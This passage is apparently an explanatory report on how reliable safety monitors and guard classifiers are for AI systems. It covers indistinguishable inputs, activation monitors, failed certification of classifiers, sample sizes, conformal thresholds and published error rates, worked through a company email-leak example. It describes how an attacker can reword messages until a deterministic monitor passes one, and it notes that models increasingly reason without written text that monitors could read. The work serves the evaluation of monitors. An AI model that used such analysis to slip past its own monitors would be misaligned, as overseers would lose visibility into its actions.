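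Amer and colleagues therefore recommend writing a tolerated error rate, the distribution of use it covers, and the assumed adversary into any rule about meaning or effect. For example, "The monitor must never pass a leak" would become something like "the monitor may miss at most 1% of leaks in ordinary staff email, and at most 5% of those from an insider who has a week to prepare".

### Cases a monitor can't tell apart

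Even when a policy is easy to define, a monitor may lack the evidence to apply it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, groups any evaluator's inputs into classes, where each class contains inputs the evaluator can't tell apart. Everything the evaluator computes, including its verdict, is the same for every input in a class. If two inputs in a class need different verdicts, the evaluator must be wrong about at least one of them.

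Suppose two emails both read "Here is the archive you asked for" and carry encrypted archives with the same name and size, but one archive holds holiday photos and the other holds the customer list. A monitor that sees only the text, name and size has to give both emails the same answer. If it answers "no", it misses the leak, and if it answers "yes", it raises a false alarm about the photos.

Randomizing the answer doesn't avoid this. If the monitor answers "yes" to both emails with probability r, it is wrong about the photos with probability r and about the customer list with probability 1 − r. These two probabilities always add up to one, even if retraining the monitor or letting it reason for longer changes r.

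Another monitor lets the company distinguish more cases only if it can tell apart two cases that the existing monitors together can't. For the archives, a program that records which files the assistant put into each one would help, but another language model that reads the same text and file details would not.

The argument is strongest when information is missing rather than hard to interpret. Mahran notes that a system that can copy its input can tell every input apart, however little it understands. Most language models can copy an ordinary email, so many of their errors must come from poor judgement of text they can distinguish. Two models that read the same email can then make different mistakes, and combining them may help. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports a preliminary test from early 2025 in which a vote among three general-purpose models detected 94% of harmful prompts,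 compared with 90% for the best single model. The test used 100 prompts, so the gain is a few prompts at most.

### Evidence from inside the model

The assistant's activations, the numbers it computes between reading and writing, could provide some of the missing evidence. The assistant read the files before it packed them, so its activations may differ between the two archives even though the emails look the same. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating activations into readable text.

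*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more attention to monitors that use activations. As models improve, they do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

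Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A monitor that relies on translated activations can still be wrong, because a translation can leave out a distinction that the activations contain. Mahran proves that when a probe gives the same reading for two cases, the model may or may not tell them apart. A translation that doesn't mention the customer list is therefore only weak evidence that the assistant didn't pack it. The person or other model that interprets the translation can also misjudge it.

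### Certified classifiers

Formal verification means proving that a program behaves correctly on a whole range of inputs without testing each one. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues applied it to guard classifiers, which are monitors with a classifier head, in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026). A range of harmful texts is hard to define mathematically, so they instead defined a region of the hidden states from which the head computes its score.

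They fed 10,000 toxic texts to each classifier, recorded the hidden states, rotated the axes so that a box would fit the states more tightly, and drew the box. In each dimension i, it runs from the lowest observed value, l_i, to the highest, u_i. The question is whether the classifier flags every point in the box, including points that none of the 10,000 texts produced.

The head computes z = w · x + b from the hidden state x, then turns z into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. It flags the text if the score is above a threshold. The logistic function always increases with z, so the lowest score in the box is at the point with the lowest z. Each dimension adds its own term, w_i x_i, to z, so we can minimize each term separately. The term is lowest at x_i = l_i if w_i is positive and at x_i = u_i if w_i is negative. These values give one corner of the box, and if the head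 flags that corner, it flags every point in the box.

For example, let z = 2x_1 − x_2, with x_1 between 1 and 3 and x_2 between 0 and 1. The worst corner is x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 1, where z is 1 and the score is 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every point in the box. If x_2 can be as high as 3, z is −1 at the worst corner and the score is 0.27, so the proof fails even if no text ever produces a hidden state near that corner.

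Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried both one large box and several smaller ones around clusters of texts. Every configuration contained a point that the classifier would not flag, so they could not certify any of them. Empty corners were one cause. Another was that some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below the thresholds, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. One such text is enough to prevent a certificate for the large box, since the box contains it by construction.

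In an ordinary test, the Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic texts and wrongly flagged only 3 of 100 harmless ones. The test was too small to reveal the misses that turned up among the 10,000.

Kezins and colleagues also tried a probabilistic version. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the hidden states of the toxic texts and calculated what share of the fitted distribution the classifier would flag. They used two thresholds, one that balanced the two kinds of error and one low enough to catch every toxic text in a small test. The false alarm figures below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

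| Classifier | Share flagged, balanced threshold | False alarms per 100 harmless texts | Share flagged, low threshold | False alarms per 100 harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 6 | 100% | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25 | 98% | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 3 | 80% | 3 |

At the threshold that gives BERT its 100%, the classifier also flags most harmless texts. A classifier that flagged everything would pass any version of this test, including the one with boxes, so a certificate means little unless the false alarm rate is reported too. The Llama figures also show that the fitted distribution can differ from real texts, because the same classifier caught every toxic text in the small test.

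A certificate for one of these boxes would still not cover every harmful text. The large box for Llama contained the hidden states of only 23% of the toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues had held back, so it would miss most new toxic texts. The boxes also cover only toxicity, not weapons, self-harm or leaked data. The proof begins at the hidden state, after the network has read the text, so it doesn't show which texts lead into the box. An attacker who rewords a message may therefore move its hidden state outside the box.

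### How many leaks a test needs

Without a proof, the company can test the monitor. If the monitor misses none of N independent harmful cases, the earlier rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on its miss rate. Only harmful cases count toward N, so a million harmless emails provide no evidence about how often the monitor misses a leak.

| Leaks tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
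|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

In the running example, the company sends about ten leaks a day, so it would take more than 800 years to collect three million. If the monitor missed one, the company would need about 4.7 million leaks to show the same bound.

A language model could write three million artificial leaks much faster, but they only count as separate tests if they are independent. Three million rewordings of 100 scenarios are closer to 100 tests than to three million, because a monitor that recognises one version of a scenario will probably recognise most of the others. The artificial leaks also need to resemble the leaks the monitor will encounter in use.

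Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies the same formula to false alarms. To certify a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. A limit of 10% requires at least 29. In one test, on an agent that operates a website, the data for setting the threshold included only 23 harmless cases, so the procedure set no threshold rather than report the absence of alarms as a success.

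More checks per task also make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate on each check and the errors are independent, it interrupts 40% of harmless tasks that need ten checks and 64% of those that need twenty. A monitor that judges every action of a coding agent therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate per check than the email monitor, which checks each message only once.

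### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

If a monitor produces a score, the designer can choose a threshold that keeps one kind of error below a set limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues do this with conformal risk control (CRC) in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). Their CRC monitor scores a text for safety as the model writes it and raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below the threshold.

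To set the threshold, the designer collects n harmless cases, called calibration cases, and counts how many of them, k, each possible threshold would flag. The method picks the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. With 999 harmless emails and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine. Adding one to each count makes the rule slightly stricter than the observed rate, to allow for a calibration sample that happens to look better than future cases.

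The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration samples the designer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still give a threshold with too many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit for all but a chosen small share of possible samples. This version usually needs more data and catches fewer unsafe texts.

The same method can limit misses if the threshold is set using harmful cases instead of harmless ones. To cap the average miss rate at 1%, the company could use 999 known leaks and pick the most permissive threshold that misses no more than nine of them. A cap of one in a million would need at least 999,999 known leaks and a threshold that misses none of them. That is fewer than the three million above only because the guarantee is weaker.

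Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on solutions to maths problems, where an "unsafe" text is a wrong solution, and on two collections of harmful chatbot conversations. Separate models provided the scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the paper published by DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate detection rates with false alarms limited to 20%:

| Texts | Source of the scores | Unsafe texts detected |
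|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions by Mistral 7B | Qwen model trained to check reasoning steps | 80% |
| Maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | the same Qwen model | 75% |
| FineHarm, harmful chatbot replies | small Qwen model trained on other FineHarm examples | 99.5% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | Llama Guard | 32% |

The CRC monitor's false alarms stayed within the limit on all the datasets, but its detection rate ranged from 32% to 99.5%. Limiting false alarms doesn't limit misses, and a threshold can't add information that the scores lack. On the red-teaming conversations, a more complex method called e-valuator, which uses the whole history of scores, detected 54%. But on average it raised its alarms about halfway through the conversation, while the CRC monitor raised them about a quarter of the way through.

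When Schirmer and colleagues limited misses instead, the limit held, but false alarms rose sharply at the strictest settings. They tested this only on the maths problems.

### When future cases differ

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the future cases to come from the same distribution. That condition can fail without an attacker, such as when the company opens an office in another country or starts using a new kind of spreadsheet. In another of Gao's tests, on agents exposed to hidden instructions, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. A gap of that size would occur about 0.2% of the time if the old and new tasks came from the same distribution.

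An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption by rewriting an email until it passes. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of leaks like those in the calibration set. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of passing, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding one that does. If the monitor always gives the same answer to the same email, the attacker can resend that one and it will pass every time. The miss rate on the attacker's emails is then 100%, even though the miss rate on ordinary leaks is still the guaranteed 1%.

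The attacker needs some way to learn which attempts pass, such as a copy of the monitor or an outside mailbox that shows which messages arrive. The company can make this harder by limiting repeated attempts and reviewing senders whose messages it repeatedly holds. Adding the successful email to the calibration set helps against that wording, but the attacker can look for another.

Amer and colleagues show that if an attacker accounts for a share α of all uses, gets a forbidden text past the monitor with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. For the email company, suppose α is one in a million, or one attack every 100 days. If half the attacks succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is $5,000 a day. The monitor's average error on ordinary mail isn't in the formula, so lowering it even to one in a billion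 would not reduce this loss.

### Measured error rates

Current guard models miss far more than one harmful text in a million. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 monitors from 17 developers, including specialised guard models and general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best of each kind missed 4% to 7% of harmful prompts and replies. The comparison left out borderline cases, so these were misses on clearly harmful text.

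The specialised models have improved since early 2025, when *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that they did worse than a general-purpose model simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. At that time, some missed every direct request in certain dangerous categories. In the newer tests, the best specialised models matched the best general-purpose ones on ordinary harmful content, and specialised models were typically about five times faster. General-purpose models still detected more jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) on three of four datasets.

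*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports both kinds of error for four widely used guard models, averaged over several benchmarks:

| Monitor | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma has the fewest false alarms but misses half of the harmful cases. Part of the difference between models comes from their thresholds, since a stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Some of the guard models were also trained on data from the benchmarks, which may have inflated their scores. These are older, fairly small models, and the best systems in *BELLS-O* did considerably better on its clearer cases.

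The rates also depend heavily on the test data. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged at most 0.25% of the texts in any harmless dataset, compared with the 4.8% above. That report's harmless texts are plainly harmless, whereas safety benchmarks often include innocent questions that sound dangerous. WildGuard made slightly more false alarms than misses in *Safety-Flag*, but its miss rate was considerably higher than its false alarm rate in *TRACE* (2026), which tests 18 guard models on the prompts, reasoning and replies of reasoning models.

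A published error rate therefore applies to a specific combination of monitor, threshold and dataset. None of these benchmarks measures leaks of confidential data in company email, so the company has to test the monitor on its own mail. The test also needs to include known leaks, because a sample of 1,000 ordinary emails would contain only about one leak.

### Why most held emails are harmless

Suppose those tests show that the monitor catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. Of the company's 10,000 daily emails, 10 are leaks and 9,990 are harmless. On an average day, the monitor catches 9.5 leaks, misses 0.5 and holds about 100 harmless emails. The probability that a held email is a leak is

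(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 8.7%.

More than nine in ten held emails are harmless, although the monitor is right about 99% of harmless emails and 95% of leaks. Harmless emails are so much more common that 1% of them outnumbers nearly all the leaks. The false alarm rate largely determines how useful a "yes" is:

| False alarm rate | Harmless emails held per day | Share of held emails that are leaks |
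|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% |

The table assumes that the monitor catches 95% of leaks in every row. With the same scores, a higher threshold for holding an email would let more leaks through, so reaching the last row would probably take a better monitor or more evidence.

A "no" looks much more reliable. Only about one in 20,000 of the emails the monitor releases is a leak, compared with one in 1,000 of all emails. But the company still leaks about 180 confidential files a year.

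Overall accuracy doesn't show how often the monitor misses leaks or raises false alarms. The monitor classifies 99.0% of emails correctly, while a program that always answered "no" would classify 99.9% correctly and catch no leaks. The company should therefore set separate limits for misses and false alarms, and test the monitor against each.
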